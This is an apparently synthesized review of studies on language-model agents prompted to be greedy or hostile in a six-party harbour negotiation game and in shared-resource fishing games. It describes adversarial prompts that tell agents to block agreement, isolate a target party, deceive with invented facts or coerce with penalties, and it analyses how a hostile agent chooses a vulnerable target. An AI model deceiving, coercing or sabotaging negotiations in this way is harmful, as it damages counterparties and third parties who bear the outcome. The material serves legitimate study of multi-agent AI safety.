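# Language model agents with adversarial instructions in negotiation and resource allocation

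## What adversarial instructions are and how their effects are measured

A large language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text in response to a prompt. Developers turn the model into an agent by connecting its output to actions, so that a line of text counts as an offer, a vote or a withdrawal from a shared stock. These agents can negotiate contracts, schedule meetings and divide budgets for a person or organisation, known as the principal. Principals want different things, and whoever writes an agent's prompt can make it act against the people on the other side.

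An adversarial instruction is text in an agent's prompt that directs it to gain at others' expense, block agreement or harm a chosen party. A greedy agent has instructions to maximise its own gain, though it still prefers a deal to no deal. A hostile agent has instructions to prevent agreement or lower another party's result. A cooperative agent seeks a result that all parties can accept, or has no competitive instruction. Researchers study these agents mostly in simulated games, where they can score every outcome and rerun the same situation with a different prompt.

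Adversarial instructions can harm two groups, partners and third parties. Partners are the other parties to a deal or the other users of a shared resource, and they can at least refuse or retaliate. Third parties bear an outcome they had no part in making, like a customer who pays a price that two sellers agreed on, or a fisher who reaches a lake after others have taken all the fish.

### How a model comes to play a role

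Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, built a six-party negotiation game with a typical structure. Each agent's initial prompt contains a shared description of the project, the agent's private points for every option, the lowest total it may accept (its acceptance threshold), and rules, including a ban on disclosing scores. At each turn, the software resends the model this prompt with the six most recent public messages and instructions for the round. The model returns a private scratchpad with its working, a short public answer with an offer, and private notes for its next turn. The other agents see only the public answer.

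Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* reran the game and traced most of the apparent leaks of secret scores to formatting errors. When a model left out a required tag, the program published the confidential text, so an apparent leak may not be a bargaining mistake.

No agent in the game receives information about the others' incentives, so cooperative agents are not told when one of the others is hostile. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) extends this setup to repeated negotiations, where trust formed in one game influences the next and the agents have a chance to identify the hostile one.

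In a shared-resource game, each agent acts by choosing a quantity. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), agents fish a common lake. Every month each agent privately submits the number of tons it wants. The software carries out all the harvests at once and publishes them, and the agents talk. The remaining fish then double, up to a ceiling of 100 tons. Piatti and colleagues worded the standard instructions to avoid priming either greed or cooperation.

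### Four kinds of instruction

The most direct adversarial instructions change the agent's goal. Abdelnabi and colleagues tell a greedy agent to seek the highest possible score but warn it "not to completely ruin the deal". They tell a hostile agent that the ideal result is a day without agreement, and suggest isolating one party by pushing for deals that party will oppose. The agent chooses which party to isolate in one version of the hostile prompt, while another version specifies the party.

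A second kind of adversarial instruction prescribes a tactic. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) distinguish three tactics: persuasion, deception and coercion. Persuasion uses arguments or framings that the other agent adopts in its own reasoning. Deception gives the other agent false information, and coercion threatens and imposes penalties. In one of their experiments, two agents negotiate a meeting slot for different users. A persuading agent might argue that mornings suit everyone, while a deceiving agent might cite a flight that doesn't exist. For coercion, Smith and colleagues also gave the agent tools to impose real penalties inside the simulation, so that it could carry out its threats.

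An agent's goals and tactics are separate in principle, because a greedy agent can argue honestly and a cooperative one can lie to save a deal. But prompts often combine them. The hostile prompt in the six-party game sets a destructive goal and also permits deception, so one cannot tell from the results which of the two caused the harm.

A third kind of adversarial instruction sets the agent's tone. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) analyses a competition between negotiation prompts. The researchers used a language model, GPT-4.5, to score each prompt from 0 to 100 for its emphasis on dominance, rated warmth in a similar way, and related both to the deals the agents reached and the value they claimed. Dominant prompts were associated with larger individual shares within agreements but had no significant effect on several other outcomes. Because the entrants wrote their own prompts, a warm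 prompt may also have been better in other respects. An agent's friendly tone is also little guide to its goal. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) argues that AI agents can combine very high warmth with very high dominance, and keep that style whatever the counterpart does, more reliably than people can.

The last kind, situational framing, describes the encounter (for instance, as a one-off meeting or a problem in game theory) or suggests a default amount, without giving an order. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) examines defaults in two games. In one, agents draw on a common stock, and a higher default can push a model to take more, which can hurt the group. In the other, agents pay into a common fund that needs a minimum total, and a higher default can help the group by pushing a model to contribute more.

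If the game really ends this month, fish left in the lake are worth nothing to the agents, and taking them all is a sensible response to the payoffs. A description counts as framing only if it leaves the payoffs unchanged, so a real short horizon is not framing.

### Writing a goal as weights

Abdelnabi and colleagues also express the goals as a formula. Agent *i* looks at the deals that clear its own acceptance threshold and picks the deal *d* with the highest value of

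$$w_i S_i(d) + \sum_{j \neq i} w_j S^*_j(d)$$

Here $S_i$ is the agent's own score and $S^*_j$ is its estimate of party *j*'s score, which it cannot see. The weights $w$ determine how much each party's score counts. A cooperative agent gives its own score no more weight than anyone else's, while a greedy agent gives its own score far more. A hostile agent with a chosen target weights its own score like a greedy agent but also gives the target's score a negative weight, so it counts every point the target loses as a gain.

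Suppose for now that three possible deals all pass the agent's threshold and that the agent's estimates are right. The weights are in the order self, partner, target.

| Deal | Self | Partner | Target | Value at (1, 1, 1) | Value at (5, 1, 1) | Value at (5, 1, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 70 | 65 | **195** | 435 | 175 |
| Y | 85 | 60 | 40 | 185 | **525** | 365 |
| Z | 75 | 65 | 10 | 150 | 450 | **410** |

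The cooperative agent chooses X, the greedy agent chooses Y, and the hostile agent chooses Z, giving up 10 points of its own to take 30 from the target.

An observer who sees only the chosen deal can't always recover the agent's instruction. With the other weights at 1, any weight above 1.4 on the agent's own score moves it from X to Y, so mildly and extremely selfish agents choose the same deal here. With a weight of −1 on the target's score, Y scores 445 and Z scores 430, so a hostile agent chooses the same deal as a greedy one.

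The hostile agent's estimates of the target's scores matter as much as its weights. Suppose it swaps the target's scores for Y and Z. With weights of (5, 1, −3), it then values Y at 455 and Z at 320, so it picks Y and leaves the target with 40 points instead of 10. Such mistakes are likely in practice. When Abdelnabi and colleagues asked agents to guess each party's preferred options before any discussion, GPT-4 was right 61% of the time and GPT-3.5 42%.

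The prompts express the goals in ordinary sentences, without giving any of these numbers as weights. The formula describes the behavior those sentences are meant to produce, and experiments have to test whether a model's offers follow it.

An agent can also be made hostile without a negative weight, by raising its no-deal payoff, the amount it receives if negotiation fails. The negotiation literature calls the underlying option the BATNA, the best alternative to a negotiated agreement. For most agents in the six-party game, the no-deal payoff equals the acceptance threshold. If an agent counts only its own payoff and would get 50 from failure, its best option among the three deals is Y, which gives it 85. No deal can give it more than 100, so if its no-deal payoff is raised to 110, it does better when negotiation fails and no concession can persuade it to agree. The hostile prompt that Abdelnabi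 and colleagues print sets the no-deal payoff at 150.

An agent that puts negative weight on a target looks for a deal that hurts the target, while an agent with a high no-deal payoff tries to avoid a deal. The printed prompts combine the two designs, since they also include an instruction to protect the agent's own score in case a deal is reached anyway.

### What the studies count

The agreement rate is the share of runs that end in a valid deal, and it depends heavily on what counts as valid. In the six-party game, a valid deal must meet the thresholds of at least five parties, including the two with a veto. GPT-4 agents in the cooperative version reached such a deal in 81% of runs, and a deal that satisfied all six parties in 33%.

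Abdelnabi and colleagues define an agent's own score as the value to that agent of the deals it proposes. This measures what the agent demands, which may differ a good deal from what it gets, since an agent can ask for 85 points in every round and finish with its no-deal payoff. The collective score is the average score of all parties for a given deal. A partner's loss is its score without the adversary minus its score with the adversary. If X is what would have happened otherwise, the example gives the following.

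| Deal | Collective score | Partner's loss | Target's loss | Lowest score | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 65.0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0.97 |
| Y | 61.7 | 10 | 25 | 40 | 0.84 |
| Z | 50.0 | 5 | 55 | 10 | 0.71 |

The partner does better under the hostile agent than under the greedy one, which is how a hostile agent can find allies. Because an average does not show this, Carrasco Pollo and colleagues also report the lowest individual score and the product of all the scores, to check that one party is not doing badly while the others do well. Between X and Z, the sum of the scores falls by 23% and the product by 82%.

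Equality in the last column is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, defined it for the total gains $R_i$ of $N$ agents:

$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |R_i - R_j|}{2N \sum_i R_i}$$

A value of 1 means that all agents gained the same amount, even if that amount was small. In the lake and two similar scenarios, agents running on Llama-3-70B reached an equality of about 91% even though they exhausted the resource in the first month of every run.

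In some games, agents share a common-pool resource, a stock that anyone in the group can draw down and that regrows if enough is left. These games need a measure of whether the stock survives. Piatti and colleagues report survival time, the number of months the stock stays above a minimum, and survival rate, the share of runs that last all 12 months. They also measure efficiency, which compares the total harvest with the best sustainable one, and over-usage, the share of harvests above the sustainability threshold. That threshold is the most a group can take in one period without shrinking the next period's stock. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), which gives one agent power over the others, also reports a separate extraction rate for the leader.

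Many measures are needed because no single number describes how well a group is doing when its members' interests partly conflict. Perolat and colleagues argued this using agents that learned by trial and error to collect apples and could temporarily remove one another from play. Late in training, the agents attacked each other more often, yet the total harvest and its sustainability both rose because fewer agents were picking at any one time.

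### The comparison without the adversary

Measurements taken with a hostile agent present mean little unless the same measurements are also taken without one. When Carrasco Pollo and colleagues ran the six-party game on GPT-4o mini, 90% of negotiations with an untargeted hostile agent ended in agreement, compared with 55% at baseline. Surprisingly, agreement was more common with the hostile agent present, whereas the 90% figure alone would have suggested that the agent had no effect. The result is fragile because each figure comes from only 20 runs, which makes the gap seven negotiations.

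The baseline must match the adversarial run in everything but the instruction, because even small changes to a prompt can have large effects. Across 16 arrangements of the reasoning steps in the cooperative prompt, GPT-4o mini's agreement rate ranged from 5% to 65%. The original greedy and hostile prompts do not quite meet this standard, because they change the guidance on how to reason in the scratchpad as well as the goal. Abdelnabi and colleagues also note that a deal in the hostile version must satisfy all five remaining parties, while the cooperative version needs any five of the six, provided they include the veto holders. That rule alone could account for some of a fall in agreement.

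In the lake experiment, by contrast, comparison with a baseline makes the adversary look less destructive. Piatti and colleagues placed a selfish newcomer among four established GPT-4o agents, and the survival rate was 33.3%, compared with 53.3% without the newcomer. With three scenarios and five runs of each, that is a drop from eight surviving runs to five. Equality fell more clearly, from 94.4% to 71.7%. The newcomer was both selfish and ignorant of the group's earlier history, and testing a newcomer with neutral instructions would have separated the two effects. For a model such as Llama-3-70B, whose agents always ruined the resource in the first month, no adversary could have lowered the survival rate.

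An agent may also ignore its instruction, so Smith and colleagues estimate two effects. One compares all runs that had the influence prompt with all runs that did not, which gives the effect of deploying an agent with that prompt. The other keeps only the prompted runs in which the agent attempted the tactic without breaking its other instructions. This second estimate may be biased, because it selects runs by what happened after the agent received the prompt and those runs may have been easier to begin with, though it seems closer to what one wants to know. In the scheduling experiment, deception raised the agent's average result by almost the same amount under both estimates, 0.29 and 0.28 respectively on a scale from 0 to 1. The baseline agent in that experiment also negotiated for its own user, but did so fairly. If it had had no stake in the outcome, the comparison would have mixed the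 effect of deceiving with the effect of bargaining at all.

### Obeying an instruction and choosing to harm

When a model sabotages a negotiation on request, this shows that it can do so and that it will comply, but not that it would do so unasked. Smith and colleagues make this point about earlier work on persuasion between agents, which they read as evidence of instruction-following rather than independent strategic capability. Their own agents are also explicitly instructed to persuade, deceive or coerce. To test whether a model would choose harmful means without being told to, researchers would have to give it an ordinary goal, make those means available and see whether it uses them.

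The partner loses 25 points whether or not the harm depends on the instruction, but the distinction matters for the remedy. Controlling who writes prompts and what models agree to do can prevent much of the harm if it depends on the instruction, but not if models behave the same way under neutral prompts.

Harm can also come from incompetence. Most of the models Piatti and colleagues tested emptied the lake under instructions that favoured neither greed nor restraint, which the researchers attribute largely to the models' failure to work out the long-term effects of each harvest. Harmless conduct can likewise come from incompetence. GPT-3.5, cast as the hostile agent in the six-party game, proposed deals that did not consistently raise its own score or hurt its target. The model often added up its own points wrongly, so a lack of skill explains this better than reluctance to do damage.

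## Six-party negotiations with one greedy or hostile agent

Research on greedy and hostile agents in a group began with the six-party game that Abdelnabi and colleagues built. They ran the adversarial versions mainly on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, so the results describe a model several generations old. The game is still worth studying closely because the researchers published the score sheets, which let readers work out how much room each party had to negotiate and which effects may come from the rules rather than the agents' conduct.

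### The harbour game

Abdelnabi and colleagues adapted the game from a negotiation training exercise. A company called SportCo wants to build a sports park in a harbour, with money from the Department of Tourism. An Environmental League wants limits on the project. The mayor and the local labour union expect to benefit but want better terms, and a group of other cities fears losing tourists. The six parties negotiate over the site (3 options), wildlife protection (3), jobs for union members (4), the size of the public loan (4) and compensation for the other cities (5). A deal takes one option per issue, so there are 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 × 5 = 720 possible deals.

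Each party has its own secret scores, up to a total of 100 points. The printed sheets come from a version that renames the parties but uses the same scores as the original, according to Carrasco Pollo and colleagues.

| Party | Acceptance threshold | What it wants most (points for its best option) |
|---|---|---|
| SportCo, the proposer | 55 | A large loan (35), no compensation (23), no preference for union members (17) |
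| Department of Tourism, the funder | 65 | A small loan (40), better conditions for wildlife (25), moderate compensation (15) |
| Other cities | 31 | High compensation (60), no loan (18) |
| Environmental League | 50 | Better conditions for wildlife (55), a site on land (45) |
| Mayor | 30 | A large loan (40), jobs for union members (24) |
| Labour union | 50 | Jobs for its members (42), a large loan (30), a site partly on water (20) |

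SportCo opens with its ideal deal, which is worth 100 points to SportCo and 19 to the Department. Over the next 24 rounds, each agent speaks four times, in shuffled order. SportCo then makes the final offer, which succeeds if it meets the thresholds of at least five parties, including SportCo and the Department.

García, Hájková and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* that the agents don't vote themselves, because the software determines each party's vote by comparing the final offer with that party's threshold. The other five agents can therefore affect the outcome only by influencing what SportCo offers.

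Under this rule, 55 of the 720 deals are acceptable, and 12 of those satisfy all six parties. A recount from the score sheets gives the same two numbers. Of the other 43 acceptable deals, 20 leave the League below its threshold, 15 the union, 8 the other cities and none the mayor. García and colleagues count 77 acceptable deals. The difference probably comes from the ten-point bonus for a unanimous deal in SportCo's prompt, since letting SportCo add it to its score gives exactly 77. The counts that follow exclude the bonus.

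### What the adversarial prompts ask for

The greedy prompt tells an agent to seek a high score without ruining the deal. It also lets the agent concede on the issues that matter least to it and trade its support for another agent's. Abdelnabi and colleagues tried this prompt on the League, on SportCo, and on the mayor and the union together.

Only the League received hostile prompts. These include instructions for preventing a deal: "You only need one more party to disagree." In the untargeted version, the League chooses which party to isolate. The targeted version names the party, describes it as easy to attack, and tells the League to turn the others against it subtly. Because the two prompts differ in all these ways, comparing their results would not show the effect of naming a target by itself.

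### How far agreement fell

The table gives GPT-4's agreement rates. The last column shows how far each one lies below the cooperative baseline, with a rough 95% interval.

| Condition | Agreement | All six satisfied | Fall in points (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cooperative | 81% | 33% | |
| League greedy | 57% | 30% | 24 (−4 to 52) |
| SportCo greedy | 27% | 9% | 54 (28 to 80) |
| Mayor and union greedy | 65% | 15% | 16 (−11 to 43) |
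| League hostile, untargeted | 63% | not reported | 18 (−9 to 45) |
| League hostile, targeted | 58% | not reported | 23 (−5 to 51) |

Abdelnabi and colleagues report 20 runs per condition and no intervals. The ones here use the standard approximation for the difference between two proportions, with $p_0$ for the baseline rate, $p_1$ for the adversarial rate and $n = 20$:

$$(p_0 - p_1) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n} + \frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}}$$

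They are also rough because some conditions must have had slightly more or fewer than 20 usable runs, since most of the published percentages are not multiples of five.

Deals clearly fell when SportCo was greedy, from 16 in 20 runs to 5 in 20. If SportCo's greed made no difference, a gap that wide would occur by chance about once in 800 comparisons. The other four conditions also had fewer deals than the baseline, but the interval for each fall includes zero. Together they averaged 61% over about 80 runs, which is 20 points below the baseline, with an interval from about 0 to 40 points. A greedy or hostile agent in a seat other than SportCo's was therefore probably associated with fewer deals on GPT-4, but the data are not enough to rank these four conditions or to establish a fall in any one of them.

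Luck is unlikely to explain much of the 81% baseline, because the same arrangement of the reasoning steps reached 86% in the version with new names. Luck was a concern because this arrangement was the best of six, and the other five scored between 15% and 60%. Picking the best of several noisy results tends to pick a lucky one, which would exaggerate every fall in the table.

Abdelnabi and colleagues also ran cooperative games in which GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, played some of the parts. Agreement was 62% with GPT-3.5 as the two beneficiaries, about the same as with a hostile League, and 50% with GPT-3.5 as SportCo. A cooperative agent that makes arithmetic mistakes can therefore lower the agreement rate as much as an agent that is trying to prevent a deal.

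### Greed and the seat it comes from

The greedy League proposed deals that were worth more to itself than its proposals in the cooperative game, but that other parties might still accept. The collective score of these deals stayed fairly high. In one run, the whole group converged on deals that gave the League its maximum score. Abdelnabi and colleagues show these gains in plots and transcripts but don't report an average.

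In one transcript, the League achieved this by offering to back the other parties on jobs, the loan and compensation in exchange for their support on wildlife. It had no points at stake on those three issues and openly told the other parties that it was flexible on them. This is ordinary bargaining and needs no false information.

An acceptable deal is harder to reach when the other parties give the League everything it wants. Of the 55 acceptable deals, 35 meet the League's threshold and 23 give it at least 70 points, but only 2 give it 100. In one printed run, the group had settled on the League's favourite site and wildlife options, and SportCo calculated that the emerging deal was worth only 44 points to it. To make up the loss, SportCo's final offer asked for the largest loan and lower compensation, which raised its score to exactly 55. According to the score sheets, that offer gave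 the Department, which has a veto, only 54 points, 11 below its threshold.

In another run, SportCo's final offer satisfied all the other parties but gave SportCo only 49 points. SportCo was counting on the bonus for unanimity to raise its score to 59. Whether this run counts as an agreement depends on the scoring. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues found that the original evaluation script lowers SportCo's threshold by ten points whether or not the deal is unanimous, and they left that adjustment out of their own runs.

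A greedy agent does more damage as SportCo than as the League because SportCo makes the final offer. If the League demands 100 points every time it speaks, SportCo can still propose something else, but no other party can replace SportCo's final offer. SportCo also has little to gain from greed. All 55 acceptable deals give it at least 55 points, 30 give it at least 60, 12 give it at least 65, and 6 give it at least 70. The best gives it 77. Holding out for 65 points, ten more than its threshold, rules out over three quarters of the acceptable deals.

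Carrasco Pollo and colleagues also quote a GPT-4 result from the original work for a game in which all six agents were greedy. The agreement rate was 26%, practically the same as when only SportCo, the proposer, was greedy, so making the other five agents greedy too seems to make little difference.

Greed is hardly good for SportCo either. Each party gets its threshold score if negotiation fails, so an agent gains from a deal only what it scores above that threshold. When SportCo is greedy, the agreement rate drops from 81% to 27%, a third of what it was, so SportCo's average surplus per deal would have to triple to make up for the lost deals. Its largest possible surplus is 22 points. Greed could therefore benefit SportCo only if cooperation had been earning it less than about 7 points above its threshold, and even then it would need close to its best deal every time. The League, at 57%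 agreement, needs only 42% more surplus per deal, so if cooperation had given it 70 points, it would break even at a little over 78.

The mayor and the union both want a large loan, so when both are greedy, they put pressure on the Department, which gets 10 points from the largest loan and 40 from the smallest. SportCo's later proposals gave the Department slightly less on average than in the cooperative game, and the amount varied more between runs.

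### The one permitted refusal

The rules allow a deal to pass with one refusal. If a hostile League refuses, the deal must satisfy all five other parties. This reduces the number of acceptable deals from 55 to 32, of which 12 suit everyone and 20 suit everyone except the League.

This rule change alone could explain the whole fall in agreement. In the cooperative game, 33% of runs satisfied all six parties and another 48% left out exactly one. If the League was the party left out in 20 of every 43 of those runs, which is its share among such deals on the score sheets, then 22% of all cooperative runs left out only the League, and about 55% would have passed the stricter test. GPT-4 reached 63% and 58% with a hostile League present. The League's real share may differ because agents do not pick deals at random, but rescoring the cooperative runs under the stricter rule would settle the question.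 Without that comparison, the agreement rates are weak evidence that the hostile agent blocked any deals.

By the same count, the number of deals left depends on which party is hostile. If the union always refused, 27 deals would satisfy everyone else, compared with 20 if the cities refused and only 12 if the mayor did. A hostile League would leave the others more deals than any of the other three parties without a veto. The mayor's refusal would hurt because the mayor has a low threshold and likes the project. Every acceptable deal already satisfies the mayor, so the others could not fall back on a deal that leaves the mayor out. A hostile SportCo could prevent a deal on its own by ending with an offer that nobody accepts.

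### Coalitions against a target

The hostile League needs another party to fall below its threshold, and the labour union is a convenient choice. Abdelnabi and colleagues print one untargeted example, in which the League chose on its own the same target that they assign in the targeted version. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues, who followed the published configuration files, identify that target as the union.

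The score sheets may explain why the union is vulnerable. Jobs for its members matter most to the union, but SportCo and the Department both score highest when union members get no preference. The League has no points on the issue, so it can side with the two veto holders without losing any. If SportCo then gives way to what looks like a consensus, only 2 of the 32 acceptable deals remain, because the others all include some union preference. Both require the largest loan, which the Department dislikes.

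In a printed transcript from the targeted game, SportCo sided with the League on options that hurt the target. Abdelnabi and colleagues conclude that attacks on a specific party were more successful, especially when the hostile agent's preferences matched those of SportCo and the Department. Their evidence about coalitions comes from reading transcripts. The agreement rates add little support, since the gap between 63% and 58% amounts to one negotiation in 20.

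The target's score is better evidence. SportCo's proposals, including the final offer, gave the target less on average in the targeted game than in the untargeted one. Again, the loss appears only in a plot, without an exact number.

The stricter rule also limits how much a hostile League can hurt the union. A valid deal in the hostile game must give the union at least its threshold of 50 points, and the union also gets 50 if there is no deal, so the League can take away the union's surplus but cannot push its score below 50. In the greedy game, the others can agree to a deal without the union, so its score can fall below 50. The two acceptable deals that give the League 100 points leave the union with 26 and 28. A greedy League can therefore hurt the union more than one instructed to attack it.

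### How the other agents responded

The untargeted League had less influence than its prompt might suggest. Its proposals were so clearly at odds with the majority that the cooperative agents often repeated what most of the others had said, and offered deals that SportCo and the Department were more likely to accept. In one transcript, an agent noted in its private scratchpad that a single party had made a very different proposal, then chose between two deals that other parties had proposed. In another, an agent noticed the odd proposal too, but still adopted some of its options.

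Abdelnabi and colleagues call this a possible sign that agents are hard to manipulate and can detect the intruder. That reads a lot into the result, because the agents noticed an unusual proposal, which an honest League with strong views on wildlife could also have made. They could have followed the majority without suspecting anyone, since their own prompts told them to look for common ground.

A majority can also be wrong about which deals will pass. In the first transcript, one of the two favoured deals gave SportCo 54 points, one point below its threshold, and the other gave the Department 56, nine points below its threshold. If SportCo had made either one its final offer, the negotiation would have failed under the strict thresholds, no matter how well the group had resisted the League.

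The agents' habit of joining the majority can also help an adversary. The greedy League won its 100 points when the others converged on its demands, and a hostile agent that first persuades the two veto holders has a majority forming behind it. The group's resistance may therefore depend on how far the adversary's opening position is from everyone else's. Cooperative agents have little time in a single game to tell a stubborn party from a hostile one, so the repeated negotiations in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* are better suited to studying whether they can tell the difference.

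All this assumes that the adversary can make offers that fit its instruction. GPT-3.5 failed in the hostile role, which showed that it could not, though such an agent can still ruin a negotiation by mistake. Even with a cooperative prompt, 19% of GPT-3.5's proposals fell below its own threshold, compared with 1.4% for GPT-4.

### Repeats on other models

Two groups at the University of Amsterdam have rerun the greedy and hostile conditions on other models. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues used 20 runs per condition, and García and colleagues used 10. The table shows the share of runs that ended in agreement, next to the original GPT-4 results.

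| Condition | GPT-4, original | GPT-4o mini, 20 runs | Qwen2.5-72B, 20 runs | GPT-4o mini, 10 runs | Qwen2.5-32B, 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cooperative | 81% | 55% | 85% | 70% | 100% |
| League greedy | 57% | 80% | 95% | – | – |
| SportCo greedy | 27% | 45% | 50% | – | – |
| Mayor and union greedy | 65% | 95% | 75% | – | – |
| Greedy, party not stated | – | – | – | 0% | 30% |
| League hostile, untargeted | 63% | 90% | 85% | 90% | 100% |
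| League hostile, targeted | 58% | 70% | 85% | 70% | 90% |

The damage from a greedy SportCo is the finding that carries over best. With Qwen2.5-72B, agreement fell by 35 points, with an interval from about 8 to 62. The ten-point fall with GPT-4o mini could easily be due to chance. García and colleagues do not state which party was greedy in their runs, but the larger fall looks like the effect of a greedy SportCo. They also tried a version in which SportCo drafts an offer alone and never hears from the other parties. In that version the greedy agent must be SportCo, and it produced no acceptable final offer with either model.

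In the hostile conditions, by contrast, agreement fell in only one of the repeats' eight comparisons with a cooperative baseline, and by only one run out of ten. It did not change in four and rose in three. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues may have scored these games more leniently than the original study did, which could hide a fall. They also report how often all six parties were satisfied, so they must have checked the hostile League's score like any other. Still, nothing in these runs suggests that a hostile League reliably prevents a deal.

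Agreement also rose on both models when the League was merely greedy. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues suggest that the other parties respond to a stubborn League by conceding earlier or forming broader coalitions. Another possible reason is that a League that presses hard on wildlife pushes the group towards the deals that can pass. Under the score sheets, 52 of the 55 acceptable deals avoid lasting damage to wildlife, largely because the Department scores nothing on the wildlife issue when a deal allows such damage. If so, the League was an unlucky choice for testing sabotage too, since the hostile prompt leaves its wildlife preferences unchanged.

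Individual scores matched the instructions more closely. In the last round, the greedy League scored 13 points above the group average on GPT-4o mini and 25 points above it on Qwen2.5-72B, and the union again did worse when it was the named target. With an untargeted hostile League, the union finished 34 points below the average on GPT-4o mini and 14 below on Qwen. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues interpret these gaps as evidence that the stronger model follows its prompt more closely. The greedy result fits that interpretation, but the hostile result could equally mean that the League did more harm to the union on the weaker model. The researchers also conclude that adversarial prompts hurt group outcomes, as the original study claimed, though their agreement rates support this only for some of the greedy conditions.

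García and colleagues suggest that a hostile agent may matter so little because SportCo barely needs the other parties. The public description of the game reveals most of what each party wants. With one call to the model and no conversation, SportCo on GPT-4o mini found an acceptable deal in 90% of runs, compared with 80% after a full negotiation. If SportCo makes little use of what it hears, lies and pressure have little effect. But the result depends on the prompt. With a fuller set of reasoning steps, conversation did help, and the same model found an acceptable deal in 30% of runs alone and 70% with the others.

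In the greedy games, inequality between the parties' scores in the final offers, measured by the Gini coefficient, rose from 0.14 to 0.27 on GPT-4o mini and from 0.12 to 0.19 on Qwen2.5-32B. In the hostile games, the coefficient stayed at 0.12 or 0.13. A group-wide measure like this can miss an attack on one party, because the victim's score is only one of six and changes in the other five may hide the loss.

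All the models in these repeats date from 2024. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues also ran the cooperative game on two newer models, distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. These reached agreement in 90% and 95% of runs and satisfied all six parties in 65% and 55%, respectively, but neither was tested with an adversary. Such models might cope better with a hostile party, because an offer that suits all six parties still passes if one of them refuses it, but they might also be more capable adversaries. A brief search found no repeat of the hostile conditions on a frontier model from 2025 or 2026.

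A repeat would need more runs, or a better way of comparing them. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026), which builds on this line of work, compares bargaining rules across 18 games and bases its inference on paired games. A similar test of a hostile agent would play each game twice with the same scores and speaking order, once with the adversarial instruction and once without. Differences in difficulty between games would then cancel out, making a 20-point fall easier to distinguish from chance.

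## Shared-resource games with a selfish or dominant agent

The evidence is mixed on whether selfish instructions do more damage in shared-resource games than in the harbour game. One would expect them to, because an agent can take fish from a shared stock without anyone's consent and before anyone can object, whereas a hostile negotiator has to win the others over to a bad deal or keep them from reaching a good one. The evidence is mixed partly because many groups ruin the stock without any adversary, and partly because an agent with special rights can do great damage on neutral instructions.

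### The arithmetic of the lake

In Piatti and colleagues' lake game, five agents fish a stock that doubles after each month's harvest, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it cannot recover.

For a stock $h$ that grows by a factor $g$ after a total catch of $x$, the sustainability threshold is

$$f = \max\{x : g(h - x) \ge h\}$$

Since the fish double, $g$ is 2 and the threshold is half the stock. The group can take 50 tons from a full lake, or 10 tons each. The table shows what happens when one agent takes 30.

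| | Greedy agent | Each of the other four | Total catch | Next month's stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes an equal share | 10 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| One takes more, the others hold | 30 | 10 | 70 | 60 |
| One takes more, the others give way | 30 | 5 | 50 | 100 |

If the others hold at 10, the agents ask for 70 tons the next month from a lake with 60, and they empty it. If the others cut to 5, the lake stays full indefinitely, but the greedy agent catches six times as much as anyone else. Equality falls from 1 to 0.6:

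$$1 - \frac{8 \times 25}{2 \times 5 \times 50} = 0.6$$

The 8 is the number of pairs that include the greedy agent, counting each pair in both orders, and the 25 is the difference between its catch and each other agent's catch.

If the greedy agent won't reduce its catch, the other four do better by giving way. Each collects 60 tons over twelve months by taking 5 a month, but at most 20 by continuing to take 10. The greedy agent gets 360 tons if they give way and at most 60 if they don't, compared with 120 under equal shares. It therefore gains from greed only when the others cut their catch to preserve the lake, and their exploitation would count as a success in a survival rate.

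The over-usage measure can also miss a large catch by one agent. As printed, the formula compares one agent's catch with the threshold for the whole group, so an agent taking 30 tons from a full lake does not count as overuse. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* instead compares each catch with an equal share of the threshold, which would count the 30 tons as overuse.

### A selfish newcomer

Piatti and colleagues ran a newcomer test on GPT-4o, the best model in their main experiment. A selfish agent joined four others after they had shared the resource for three months. In the fishing scenario, the newcomer's prompt describes someone who wants to expand a fishing business, does not care whether the lake has fish in future, and will break rules to make money. The researchers ran the same test in two other scenarios with the same arithmetic, one with shepherds on a common pasture and one with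 factory owners who pollute a river.

The table compares GPT-4o groups with and without the newcomer, over five runs in each scenario. Gain is the average harvest per agent, and the sustainable maximum over twelve months is 120.

| Scenario | Surviving runs | Mean survival (months) | Gain | Equality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | 5 → 5 | 12.0 → 12.0 | 71.4 → 81.0 | 98.0 → 85.8 |
| Pasture | 1 → 0 | 6.6 → 4.4 | 57.9 → 11.5 | 94.7 → 86.7 |
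| River | 2 → 0 | 9.2 → 3.4 | 68.8 → 12.0 | 90.5 → 42.7 |
| All three | 8 → 5 | 9.3 → 6.6 | 66.0 → 34.8 | 94.4 → 71.7 |

Over all 15 runs, the survival rate fell by 20 points, with a rough 95% interval from a 55-point fall to a 15-point rise. If the newcomer had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear in nearly half of such comparisons. The survival figures alone are therefore weak evidence about whether the newcomer did any harm.

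In the lake scenario, the fish stock survived all five runs with the newcomer, though five runs are too few to rule out a true survival rate of only about half. The average catch also rose. GPT-4o's groups had been taking only about 60% of what they safely could, and the runs with the newcomer used some of the remainder. The appendix table for the lake compares the newcomer's result with a baseline gain of 108.8, but that row repeats GPT-4-turbo's figures.

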